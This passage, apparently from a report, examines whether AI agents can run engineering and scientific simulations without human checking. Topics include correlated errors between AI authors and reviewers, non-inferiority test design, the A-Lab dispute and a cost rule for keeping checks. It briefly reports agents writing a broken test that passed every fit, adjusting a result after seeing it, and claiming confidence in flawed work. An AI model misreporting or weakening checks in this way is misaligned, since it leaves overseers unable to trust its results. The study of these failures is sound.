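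Another mistake affected a check itself. In an analysis of Higgs bosons, the agents wrote a test of how well their statistical model fitted the data, and every fit got a p-value of about 0.99. If a model is correct, such p-values should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so a whole series near 0.99 suggests that the test is broken. The faulty test would have passed a bad fit as readily as a good one. The agents eventually replaced it with a standard test, which the main fit passed only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.065.

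In the same analysis, the first result from the full data was a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, where theory predicts 1. The agents then replaced a background level they had assumed with one they had measured, and the result became 1.20 ± 1.13. The correction makes sense, but the agents made it after seeing the first result, and it brought the signal strength closer to the predicted value. Moreno and colleagues say that a human reviewer should check whether seeing the result influenced a change like this.

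Eight of nine numerical results in the project were within two standard deviations of published values, though some of the agents' uncertainties were large. Moreno and colleagues examined only two of the six main analyses closely and didn't run the framework without its reviewers, so it is unclear how much the reviewers improved the results. The agents often identified a weakness correctly but didn't fix it. Moreno and colleagues regard AI review as a complement to human review.

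### Do the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes?

In all three systems, the AI reviewer ran on the same language model as the author. This matters because a second opinion is worth less if both opinions rest on the same misunderstanding. Suppose that a share $a$ of all results is wrong and that, for a share $c$ of these errors, the reviewers have the same misconception as the author and always approve. Each reviewer independently misses any other error with probability $m$. With $n$ reviewers, the share of all results that are wrong and still get through is

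$$a\left[c+(1-c)\,m^n\right]$$

If 10% of results are wrong and a reviewer misses 20% of errors, 2% of results are wrong and undetected after one fully independent reviewer, and 0.4% after two. If the reviewers share half of the author's misconceptions, the figures are 6% and 5.2%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot reduce the share below 5%.

Nobody has measured $c$ for simulation work, but the experiments with Kimi suggest it isn't zero. The violations Kimi's Inspector missed mostly concerned the constraints that were hardest for Kimi's Creator to meet.

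Tests on other tasks suggest the same. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and judge each other's answers. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the reviewer had accepted it. This gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed those of a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so all of them were much weaker than today's best.

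Using a model from another company doesn't make an AI reviewer fully independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Guessing at random among the wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language models and specialised decision models that scored work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of the decision models had made with high confidence.

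In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than Opus.

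Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it would naturally make, and it may understate the advantage of having a different model review the work. None of the same-model review records included the model's raw output, and Song excluded one run of uncertain origin. The mixed pair still missed more than four in ten errors, which is a lot for a team that wants to do without a human reviewer.

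A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author can still help if it brings new evidence. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can concentrate on one claim, look up a source that the author never opened, repeat a calculation, follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures, or compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they disagree. In the urban wind tests, WindPilot's reviewer ran on the author's model and still found a wrong heat flow by comparing the files with the requirements. By contrast, just telling an agent to reflect on its files made no difference in Shi and Zhang's OpenFOAM test. For the Leeds study, asking the reviewer to recalculate the wind speed at the café from the raw data would therefore be more useful than asking whether the report looks right.

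### Who decides what to check?

Many of the checks in the GEOS system exist because its developers saw something go wrong. They added the comparison of injection schedules after the language model failed to follow the requested schedule. They also found that GEOS crashes if a deck combines a certain type of well with faults created during the run. The system now recognises a request for this combination and passes it to a person before writing the deck. It would not flag another incompatible combination that nobody has come across yet.

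New physics therefore needs new rules. Taverniers and colleagues had to write a separate procedure for faults that can slip, and they don't claim that the system can handle unfamiliar problems without such work. Similar preparation helped in their OpenFOAM tests. One problem, with heat flowing between five regions, needed 56 consistent input files. The language model failed to produce a working set in any of five attempts, even with a complete example. When code supplied the missing files from prepared templates, all five attempts worked.

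AI can also help write the rules. Taverniers and colleagues used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help with the code for preparing and checking decks, under the lead author's direction and review. This reduces how much programming specialists have to do, but someone still has to make sure the check is right. Hamdi and colleagues found that some agents' tests contained the same mistake as the code they were testing, and the faulty test of fit in JFC shows that a broken check can look reassuring.

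Tested components can also fail in combination. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents well-tested tools instead of letting them write everything from scratch. But two tools may use different units, reference frames or approximations, and an agent may not notice. A check on the data's format won't find the conflict if both tools expect just a number. Menzo and colleagues propose giving each tool a machine-readable list of its scientific assumptions, which software could compare. High energy physics has no shared system of this kind yet, so people still have to verify how the tools fit together.

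These checks may miss mistakes made earlier, when someone decides what to simulate. In the Leeds study, code can confirm that all 108 calculations finished and used the right inlet speeds. But if the request left out the approved tower next door, comparing the work with the request would reveal no error. The critic tested by Taverniers and colleagues might also miss the omission, since all the contradictions it found concerned explicit requirements. Taverniers and colleagues leave experts to decide whether the simulated scenarios cover the practical problem.

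### Why a proof is easier to check than a simulation

In mathematics, software can settle whether a proof is correct. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it, or whether anyone could read all of it. People only need to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

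Similarly, a request for a simulation may not describe what the client needs. Even if it does, the result can still be wrong, because the solver computes an approximate solution, the equations simplify the physics, and the values for the rock or the wind come from incomplete measurements. A formal proof could show that a program solves its equations within a certain error, but it couldn't show that the permeability in the input deck matches that of the rock at the site.

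The closest equivalent in simulation is a problem with a known exact solution. Taverniers and colleagues used one for a column of wet soil-like material that settles under a load as the water drains out. With 80 cells and short time steps, the pressure that GEOS computed was within 0.34% of the exact solution at the four times they compared. This is strong evidence that GEOS solves these equations correctly. It is much weaker evidence for simulations of a storage site with two fluids and several faults, which has no known exact solution. Those simulations have to be compared with measurements, and someone has to judge whether measurements from one site, or from the first few years of injection, are good evidence for the prediction the client wants.

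## What would show that an unsupervised workflow is as reliable as a supervised one?

Engineers who check simulations make mistakes too, so an automated workflow that replaces them need only be right about as often as they are, with mistakes that do no more harm. To show this, researchers would have to measure both the workflow and the engineers on the same kind of work. They have published many measurements of automated workflows, but few of specialists doing the same tasks.

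### How much do specialists disagree?

Nuclear engineers have worried for decades that a simulation's results can depend on who runs it. They use programs such as RELAP5 and CATHARE to predict what would happen in a reactor if, say, a cooling pipe broke. In exercises called International Standard Problems, several teams simulate the same experiment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) reports that the results varied widely even when the teams used the same program. The agency calls this the user effect, meaning any difference between calculations that use the same version of a program and the same specifications.

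Much of the user effect comes from choices that the specifications leave open. An analyst has to represent a three-dimensional reactor as a network of mostly one-dimensional zones, and two analysts may divide the same vessel differently. Analysts also choose between physical models, estimate uncertain values such as pressure losses, and can override the time step. Some make input errors. Experienced analysts may also adjust the input to make up for a known weakness of the program, so part of the variation reflects skill. Many later exercises showed that newer programs had not brought the drastic reduction in the user effect that nuclear engineers had expected.

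Some comparisons don't separate the analyst's effect from the program's. In *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions*, six teams simulated one natural circulation test with five programs. Only two teams can have used the same program, so most of the differences could come from either the program or the analyst. Analysts also disagree about how uncertain their results are. In a doctoral thesis on reactor simulation, Kovtonyuk found that the calculated uncertainty depends greatly on judgements about which inputs to vary and by how much.

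Two exercises in medical engineering measured the spread. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked research groups to simulate a simplified nozzle and a blood pump without seeing the laboratory measurements. The 28 groups that simulated the nozzle made their largest errors where the flow separates from the wall after the narrow section. For the pump, 57% of the predicted pressures were within one standard deviation of the average measurement.

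In the 2015 International Aneurysm CFD Challenge, 26 teams received the same scans of five bulging arteries in the brain. They extracted the shape of each artery, chose the blood flow and calculated the friction of the blood on the wall, which may help doctors judge the risk of rupture. The middle half of the teams' answers spanned up to 56% of the typical value. This range fell to less than 30% after the organisers divided each answer by the friction in the healthy artery next to the bulge. The answers of more experienced teams weren't noticeably closer to each other.

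Measuring an error rate requires a reference answer. The spread between teams' results is not enough, because teams that agree can share a mistake. The test of the PHREEQC specialist provides a suitable baseline for comparison, but only for one person. Specialists differ so much that comparing an agent with a single engineer may reveal more about that engineer than about supervised work in general.

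### When agents beat the experts

Agents can do better than specialists on tasks with a trusted score. *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (Wang, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) studied three programs that analyse biomedical images. Polaris finds glowing spots that mark single molecules, Cellpose outlines cells, and MedSAM outlines features such as skin lesions. Each needs code to prepare the images and clean up the output, which the program's developers had worked on for months or years.

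An AI agent wrote its own versions and scored each one on 25 to 100 images with known answers. Wang and colleagues then tested the best versions on separate images.

| Task | Developers' code | Basic agent | Agent shown the developers' clean-up code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots (Polaris) | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Cells (Cellpose) | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| Skin lesions (MedSAM) | 0.820 | 0.971 | 0.888 |

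The spot score is F1, which combines the share of real spots that the program finds with the share of reported spots that are real. Each of the other two tasks has its own measure, so scores can't be compared across rows.

The best spot-detection score, 0.929, depended on expert knowledge. The brightness threshold for counting a peak as a spot works best near 0.9, but the language models tended to choose lower values. The reasoning model o3 proposed values around 0.5 in almost half of its attempts. Seeing the developers' code helped the agent find the right range, but on the skin images it narrowed the agent's search and lowered its score.

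Wang and colleagues also chose which score to report in a way that overstates the agent's performance. Each version of the agent ran 20 times and produced 1,200 pairs of functions. Wang and colleagues picked the 15 pairs that had scored best during development, ran all 15 on the test images and reported the highest score. A scientist using the code has to pick one pair before seeing any test results.

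The supplement to the conference version of *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (2026) shows how much this could matter. Among the top ten pairs from each run, 95.5% beat the developers' code on the test images for skin lesions and 80.5% did so for cells, but only 10.5% did so for spots. If each of 15 finalists had an independent 10.5% chance of beating the developers, the chance that at least one would is

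$$1-0.895^{15}\approx 81\%$$

The actual finalists were probably better than this, since they came from the top of all 20 runs. Still, the spot result, 0.929 against 0.841, is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for skin lesions and cells are more dependable, although the gain for cells is tiny. Over four random divisions of the cell images, the agent averaged 0.411 and the developers' code 0.408, and the agent was ahead each time.

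The developers had also written some of their code for many kinds of image, while the agent tuned its code to one. Such tuning is useful to a laboratory with one kind of image, but it doesn't show that the agent would beat an expert who spent a week on the same images.

Agents did worse when they had to do more of the work themselves. *ReX-MLE* (2025) gave three agents, AIDE, R&D Agent and ML-Master, complete medical-imaging challenges, and they fell short of expert practice because they lacked the necessary knowledge and engineering skill. By contrast, a commercial version of AIDE beat the developers' code on all three of Wang and colleagues' tasks, where it could change only the code around a fixed main program. Both studies used models much less capable than those of December 2026.

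An agent can try 1,200 versions of some code if it can score each one against labelled images within minutes. The Leeds wind study has no such reference data before the tower is built. Wind-tunnel measurements at a few doorways could provide it, and an agent could tune its mesh and turbulence model to match them. But the agent could overfit to those measurements. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of trials in an automatic search for better spot-detection settings, the score on the development images fell from 0.733 to 0.718, while the score on the test images rose from 0.877 to 0.910.

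### Why "no difference found" doesn't mean equal

A small experiment will usually miss even a large difference in reliability between a workflow run with an engineer and the same workflow run without one. If such an experiment finds no statistically significant difference, that doesn't show the engineer is unnecessary.

In the HLER experiment, for example, removing the human gates from the full system added three failures in 20 runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated with Newcombe's method, runs from 12 percentage points fewer failures to 40 points more. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the gates make the system more reliable.

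Many studies of agents don't allow even this comparison. In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026), agents developed medical-imaging models, but the researchers acknowledge that they used a single random seed, gave no confidence intervals and did not compare the agents' models with ones built by people. Such a study can show that an agent can do a task, but not that it does so as reliably as a person.

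A non-inferiority test asks a more useful question. Before the experiment, the researchers state how much worse the automated workflow may be, which is called the margin. If $p_A$ is the failure rate of the automated workflow, $p_S$ that of the supervised one and $\delta$ the margin, they have to show that

$$p_A-p_S<\delta$$

The results show that the unsupervised workflow is as reliable only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below $\delta$. A small experiment has a wide interval, so it fails the test. A team that wants to find no difference therefore has to run enough cases, whereas in an ordinary comparison it would benefit from running too few.

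### Designing the test

For wind studies, researchers could collect several hundred requests from councils and developers, including some with contradictions or missing information. Both workflows would start from the same requests, in the form a consultant would normally receive them. A test that started from a finished specification would leave out the decisions that automatic checks are worst at judging. The supervised workflow would use several engineers, with the time and information they normally have.

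Independent specialists would then judge the conclusions, with names, approval records and other clues removed so that they couldn't tell which workflow had produced them. They would also need a reference for comparison, such as wind-tunnel measurements or a more detailed simulation by another team. Studies that a workflow stops or hands back should be counted separately from successes and failures.

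The judges should also record what kind of mistake each workflow makes. *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse brain images, divides wrong conclusions into overly cautious and overly certain ones. In a wind study, an overly cautious report might lead a developer to pay for an unnecessary screen, while an overly certain one might lead to the approval of a doorway where the wind can knock someone over.

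Suppose the researchers decide that a dangerous approval is ten times as bad as an unnecessary screen. The average harm per study is then

$$L=10\,p_{\text{danger}}+p_{\text{screen}}$$

A workflow with 1% dangerous approvals and 4% unnecessary screens has $L=0.14$. Another with 4% dangerous approvals and 1% unnecessary screens is also wrong 5% of the time, but its $L$ is 0.41, almost three times as high. The factor of ten is a judgement about harm, so the people affected by the decision should have a say in setting the factor, and it has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

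The margin needs the same care. If supervised studies fail 5% of the time, a margin of five points allows the automated workflow to fail almost twice as often and still pass. That margin could even hide the whole benefit of supervision. If the same automated workflow fails 8% of the time without an engineer and 5% with one, the engineer prevents three failures in every 100 studies, but the two workflows would still count as equivalent for practical purposes in a large enough test. When drug researchers compare a new drug with an established one, they avoid a similar problem by choosing a margin smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo. Doing the same for simulation requires first measuring how many failures the engineer's review prevents.

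### How many runs would it take?

A perfect score on a few runs is weak evidence. For $n$ successes in $n$ independent runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{n}{n+1.96^2}$$

Five successes out of five give a lower limit of 57% on the success rate, so the true failure rate could be above 40%. The complete GEOS system succeeded 20 times out of 20, which gives a lower limit of 84%.

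To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, a team needs enough runs without a failure that such a streak would be unlikely at a failure rate of 1%:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge 299$$

A single failure raises the requirement to 473 runs.

Comparing two workflows takes more work still. The approximate number of runs for each workflow is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_S(1-p_S)\right]}{(\delta-(p_A-p_S))^2}$$

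The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly accepting an inferior workflow to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing if the assumed failure rates are right.

| Automated workflow fails | Supervised workflow fails | Margin | Runs per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 points | about 300 |
| 5% | 5% | 2 points | about 1,860 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 point | about 1,550 |
| 3% | 5% | 5 points | about 120 |

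If each supervised study needs an hour of checking, 300 of them take an engineer almost eight working weeks. With a margin of two points, the checking would take about a year. The last row shows that if the automated workflow is truly better than the supervised one, far fewer runs are needed to show that it is as reliable.

Giving both workflows the same tasks can also reduce the number of tasks needed. Tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't distinguish the workflows, so the number depends on how often only one of them fails. If each fails on 5% of tasks and half of those failures are on the same tasks, exactly one workflow fails on 5% of tasks. About 160 tasks are then enough for a five-point margin.

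### Why repeats and old results count for less

These calculations assume that each run is an independent test, but repeating the same task mostly shows whether the workflow is consistent. An agent will probably interpret the same request the same way each time, correctly or not. The 100 repeats of one set-up in the OpenFOAMGPT 2.0 tests therefore can't replace tests on 100 different problems.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If each task is run $m$ times and the correlation between runs of the same task is $\rho$, then $N$ runs are worth about

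$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a team runs 30 tasks ten times each, with no failures and a correlation of 0.5. Its 300 runs are worth about 55, so it can rule out failure rates above roughly 5% but not above 1%. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on microscope images, uses three runs per task. At the same correlation, three runs are worth one and a half.

Different tasks can also be related. Thirty wind studies adapted from the same tutorial may all fail because of one bad default setting, and the 108 flow calculations in the Leeds study share a mesh design and a turbulence model. A team that wants to know how its workflow handles new buildings has to sample new buildings, and it should count each conclusion as one unit.

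The 299 clean runs show only how one model behaved with one harness, one set of instructions and one solver version. A new model version may be better on average but make a mistake that the old one never made, so its reliability would have to be tested again. Changing the harness can matter just as much. *BIABench* cites another benchmark, BiomniBench, in which the choice of harness changed the scores by more than a model generation did.

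The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that safety analysts use an identified, frozen version of their program. A team that rents its language model from another company may be unable to freeze it for long. The team can instead keep a set of test tasks that the agent never sees during development, and rerun them after every change. If the agent fails tasks that the old version passed, the team would have reason to stop and investigate. Passing all of 50 tasks would only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

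### How much evidence does a decision need?

Few teams can run 1,860 supervised studies, and many decisions don't need that many. Engineering standards account for this by requiring more evidence when a wrong simulation could do more damage.

V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that ASME published in 2018, starts with the question the simulation should answer and the role it will play in the decision. The modeller then rates the influence of the simulation compared with other evidence and the consequence of a wrong decision, which together determine the model risk. The higher the risk, the more thoroughly the modeller has to test the program, the numerical error, the inputs and the agreement with measurements. The standard leaves the exact targets to the modeller, who has to justify them.

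The Leeds rules show how the two ratings can differ. For a 25-metre block, the simulation may be the council's only evidence about the wind, so its influence is high. A 40-metre block also requires a wind-tunnel test, which could reveal a mistake in the simulation, so the simulation has less influence. The consequences depend on the question, since a mistake about the café terrace may leave customers uncomfortable, while one about the 15 m/s safety limit could lead to injuries. A team might accept a fully automated workflow for comparing early designs after a few dozen successful tests, but ask for several hundred, or keep the engineer, when using it to show that an entrance is safe.

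NASA's standard for models and simulations also considers both the consequences of a decision and the simulation's influence on it. Its first edition, from 2008, rated a simulation's credibility on eight factors, including the qualifications of the people involved and the model's history of use. Both are hard to apply to an agent. A degree and ten years of experience are evidence that an engineer will cope with an unfamiliar problem, but an agent's good results on one type of problem are weaker evidence that it will cope with another. An agent's history of use also becomes less relevant when its underlying model changes.

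In 2023 the FDA published guidance that applies the V&V 40 approach to simulations in regulatory submissions for medical devices. It covers physics-based models, not stand-alone machine learning. If an agent builds a physics-based model of a heart valve, the manufacturer can validate that model like any other, but the evidence applies only to that model. If the agent builds a new model for every patient, the manufacturer also needs to know how often it builds a bad one, and only a test over many patients can show that.

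Nuclear practice relies heavily on the people doing the work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wants experienced users to do important safety studies, an independent engineer to check the assumptions, and records that trace every number in the input to its source. An automated workflow could keep such records more consistently than a person. Replacing the experienced user and the independent engineer would require test results that justify the same trust.

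### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known case of specialists rechecking autonomous results involves the A-Lab, an automated laboratory. *Nature* later corrected the laboratory's claim to have made 41 new materials. The A-Lab takes its targets from a database of materials whose stability has been predicted by computer. Robots mix and heat the ingredients and measure how the resulting powder scatters X-rays. Software then compares the pattern with the one expected for the target, decides whether the synthesis worked and, if it didn't, adjusts the recipe. The 41 reported successes came from 58 targets.

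The software's decision is difficult because different materials, or mixtures of materials, can produce almost the same X-ray pattern, even though the positions and heights of its peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. Within days of the paper's publication in November 2023, Robert Palgrave objected that some of the proposed structures didn't resemble the data at all. Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported. He also conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

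Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others then went through the results one by one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found problems with 35 of the 36 materials that the A-Lab's researchers had classed as full successes. (Two of the 36 had needed human help, and the researchers had classed seven further materials as partial successes.) Some had more than one problem:

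| Problem | Materials affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order | 24 |
| The proposed structure fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit wasn't the predicted one | 8 |
| The material was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns materials in which two metals can occupy the same positions in a crystal. The database predicted that the metals would alternate in a regular pattern, which would make the material new, but in many cases chemists already knew a version in which the metals are mixed at random.

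Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. If magnesium and nickel alternated regularly, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the measured pattern has none there. The distance after which the crystal repeats also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 Å (ångströms, ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, so for a mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel we would expect

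$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times4.214+\tfrac{1}{4}\times4.172\approx4.203\ \text{Å}$$

The A-Lab's own file gives 4.203 Å. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Five of the other materials are probably related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, so they don't regard their own fits as definitive.

The A-Lab's researchers reanalysed the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026), they confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They removed another material because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated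 crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) gives the error rate as 12%, which would fit the drop from 41 materials to 36.

One group of specialists found errors in 35 of 36 reported successes, and another confirmed 36 of 40. The two sets of 36 aren't the same, and the groups were partly answering different questions, because a material can have the composition the robots aimed for and still be something chemists have known for decades. But the groups also disagreed about whether the X-ray data supported the proposed structures. *Nature* had reviewers assess the second analysis, although the second group was checking its own laboratory's results.

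A blinded comparison, using a definition of "new" that everyone had accepted beforehand, could have settled more of this. It would also have needed chemists working on the same targets, to show how often people make the same mistakes. Even if the correction is right about all 40 materials, 36 successes give a 95% interval of 77% to 96% for the success rate.

The errors came partly from removing people from the laboratory and partly from the database, which had predicted ordered materials without considering that the metals might mix at random. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes the same weakness in newer prediction tools. Microsoft's MatterGen, for example, predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the material made in the laboratory was disordered. A chemist could have caught the A-Lab's problem by checking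 the list of targets before the robots started, but might have missed it by checking only the final X-ray fit.

The A-Lab still runs day and night, at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026). Dairaghi reports that its researchers have since published a method that sends ambiguous X-ray results to an expert. How well this works depends on which results the software classifies as ambiguous. If it sent only poor fits, the expert would not see Mg₃NiO₄, because the disordered structure in the A-Lab's file matches the compound's X-ray pattern fairly well.

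## At which points should people stay in the workflow?

The A-Lab's researchers want an expert to look at ambiguous results at the end. Many other teams have people choose the question and the method at the beginning, then leave the rest to software. Whether either point deserves an engineer's time depends on how often a check there finds an error and how much harm the error would otherwise do.

### What laboratories and companies do now

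*An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for LAMMPS built at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In its minimal mode, the user names the property to compute and the agent does everything else, including choosing the potential that describes the forces between atoms. For copper, it compared 101 published potentials. In the expert mode, the user adds detailed instructions, a preferred potential or a template for the input script. The user can also interrupt the agent and overrule its choices. But neither mode requires anyone's approval, so both count as fully automated if the user doesn't step in.

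The agent was tested on aluminium using GPT-5, and its results were compared with those of LAVA, a toolkit with fixed procedures for such calculations. The minimal mode was enough for several standard properties but not for the melting point.

| Method | Melting point of aluminium |
|---|---|
| Agent, one-sentence prompt | 868 ± 5 K |
| Agent, detailed instructions | between 947 and 950 K |
| LAVA | 934 ± 20 K |

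Somasundaram and colleagues think the first result was too low because the language model lacked information about the two-phase method, which puts solid and liquid side by side and looks for the temperature at which neither grows. But the one-sentence prompt named this method, and the agent's script did place solid next to liquid. The script ran only one simulation, from a guess of 930 K, and didn't check whether both were still there at the end. The detailed instructions were for the agent to try a series of temperatures and narrow down the range.

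The stated uncertainty of 5 K did not reveal that the result was 66 K below LAVA's. Anyone who knows that aluminium melts at about 933 K would have noticed the error. Software might have noticed it too. In a run that gave 940.6 K, a second agent searched the literature and found a published value of about 933 K for a similar model of aluminium. A new alloy may have no published value, so an expert would have to examine the method itself.

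Even detailed instructions leave choices open. Somasundaram and colleagues gave the same instructions to an earlier system, developed by a team that included two Argonne researchers. That system simulated a block of metal with about 2.6 times the volume and planned four times as many steps for each temperature, which would make the calculation much slower.

NVIDIA (2026) found less need for expert instructions when it tested its own simulation toolkit. Claude Code wrote 45 programs from prompts that varied in detail, and all the results agreed with established references, but the programs covered only three problems. NVIDIA still expects the researcher to decide what to simulate and to recognise a physically meaningful result.

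These two tests produced measurements, though the developers ran them themselves. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) is a press release describing the laboratory's own agents, which run complex simulations from start to finish. Argonne wants many more scientists to be able to use such simulations. Some of these new users will have little experience recognizing wrong results, which makes the checks inside the workflow more important.

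In seven of the eight projects in OpenAI's field report on scientific software, people designed the tests, investigated discrepancies and decided when the work was finished. They couldn't leave that last decision to the agents, which often expressed confidence in work that OpenAI describes as containing clear errors. These accounts are self-reported, since the people who did the projects wrote the case studies.

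AI companies have also published figures on their own research. This work is mostly programming and experiments with AI models, so the figures are weak evidence of error rates in simulation, but they show how much a company with very good agents still leaves to people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished a task without anyone stepping in.

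| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents have improved, but researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to give them. Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI had needed at least one human intervention.

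Google DeepMind published a similar measurement in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people took part, not how often they prevented a mistake. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing his own laboratory, and his statement doesn't update the 88% figure.

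People also keep the decisions at the start and end of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's staff as setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to deploy a system. Liao and colleagues similarly found that academic scientists typically brought their own research questions to ChatGPT and asked it to refine or evaluate them. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline without needing an engineer's approval for each step. Claude then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use, a step that would affect other people's work.

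### A rule for keeping a check

None of these organisations gives a general rule for when a check is worth keeping, but a simple one follows from the costs. Suppose a check takes time $c$, finds an error in a share $p$ of runs, and each error it finds would have cost $L$ if it had escaped. The check pays for itself if

$$pL>c$$

A 60-minute check that finds an error in 10% of runs saves time if each error would otherwise waste more than 10 hours. If it finds an error in only 1% of runs, the threshold is 100 hours.

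Only errors that nothing else would catch count towards $p$. If the team adds a program that finds four-fifths of the errors the engineer used to find, $p$ falls from 10% to 2%, and a missed error must waste 50 hours, rather than 10, for the engineer's one-hour check to break even. The check may then be unnecessary, or the engineer could use the hour to look for something the program can't test.

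False alarms add to the cost of checking. Suppose 12.5% of runs contain an error and the engineer finds 80% of these, which gives the 10% above. If the engineer also stops 10% of the sound runs, and each false alarm wastes two hours, the break-even cost becomes

$$\frac{1+0.875\times0.10\times2}{0.10}\approx 11.8\ \text{hours}$$

The rule tends to favour early checks, because they are often quick and an error usually takes more work to fix the later someone finds it. In the Leeds study, checking that the list of buildings includes the approved tower next door might take 15 minutes. If discovering the omission after the simulations would add 20 hours of work, the early check saves time on average as long as it finds such an omission in more than one study in 80.

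Estimating $L$ is the hardest part, partly because the team that pays for the check may not be the one that suffers from the error. A consultant might count only the 20 hours needed to correct a report, and leave out the much greater harm to someone who falls in a gust at the entrance. The consultant would then check too little.

### Three studies with different risks

Three jobs for the Leeds consultant show how the rule works. The first is a parameter sweep of 200 shapes and positions for a screen beside the café, using a model that already agrees with wind-tunnel measurements. The second is to find out whether hot fumes from the café's kitchen will reach the flats above, and it is the team's first simulation to combine wind, heat and fumes. In the third, the council has to decide whether the main entrance meets the 15 m/s safety limit.

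| | Sweep on a validated model | First study with newly coupled physics | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The developer and the engineer | The council, with a specialist in heat and airflow | The council, which also sets the limit |
| What code checks | Only the screen changed; each run converged, conserved mass and stayed in the validated range | Air, heat and fumes balance; without heat and fumes, the wind matches the earlier study | All of the usual checks, plus a comparison of every setting with the approved specification |
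| What a person approves | The procedure, once, and the best few designs | The physical models, each stage and the first full result | The specification, the evidence and the conclusion |
| What someone audits at random | 10 of the 200 runs | 10 input values, traced to their sources | Some approved studies, repeated by another team |

The costs and error rates in the following calculations are invented, and a team would have to replace them with its own.

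Checking each of the sweep's 200 runs for 15 minutes would take 50 hours. If the check finds an error in 1% of runs and a missed error wastes five hours, each check saves an average of only three minutes, less than the 15 it takes. But a mistake in the shared procedure could spoil all 200 runs. If that would waste 60 hours and a review has a 5% chance of finding such a mistake, the review saves an average of three hours, so a two-hour review is worthwhile.

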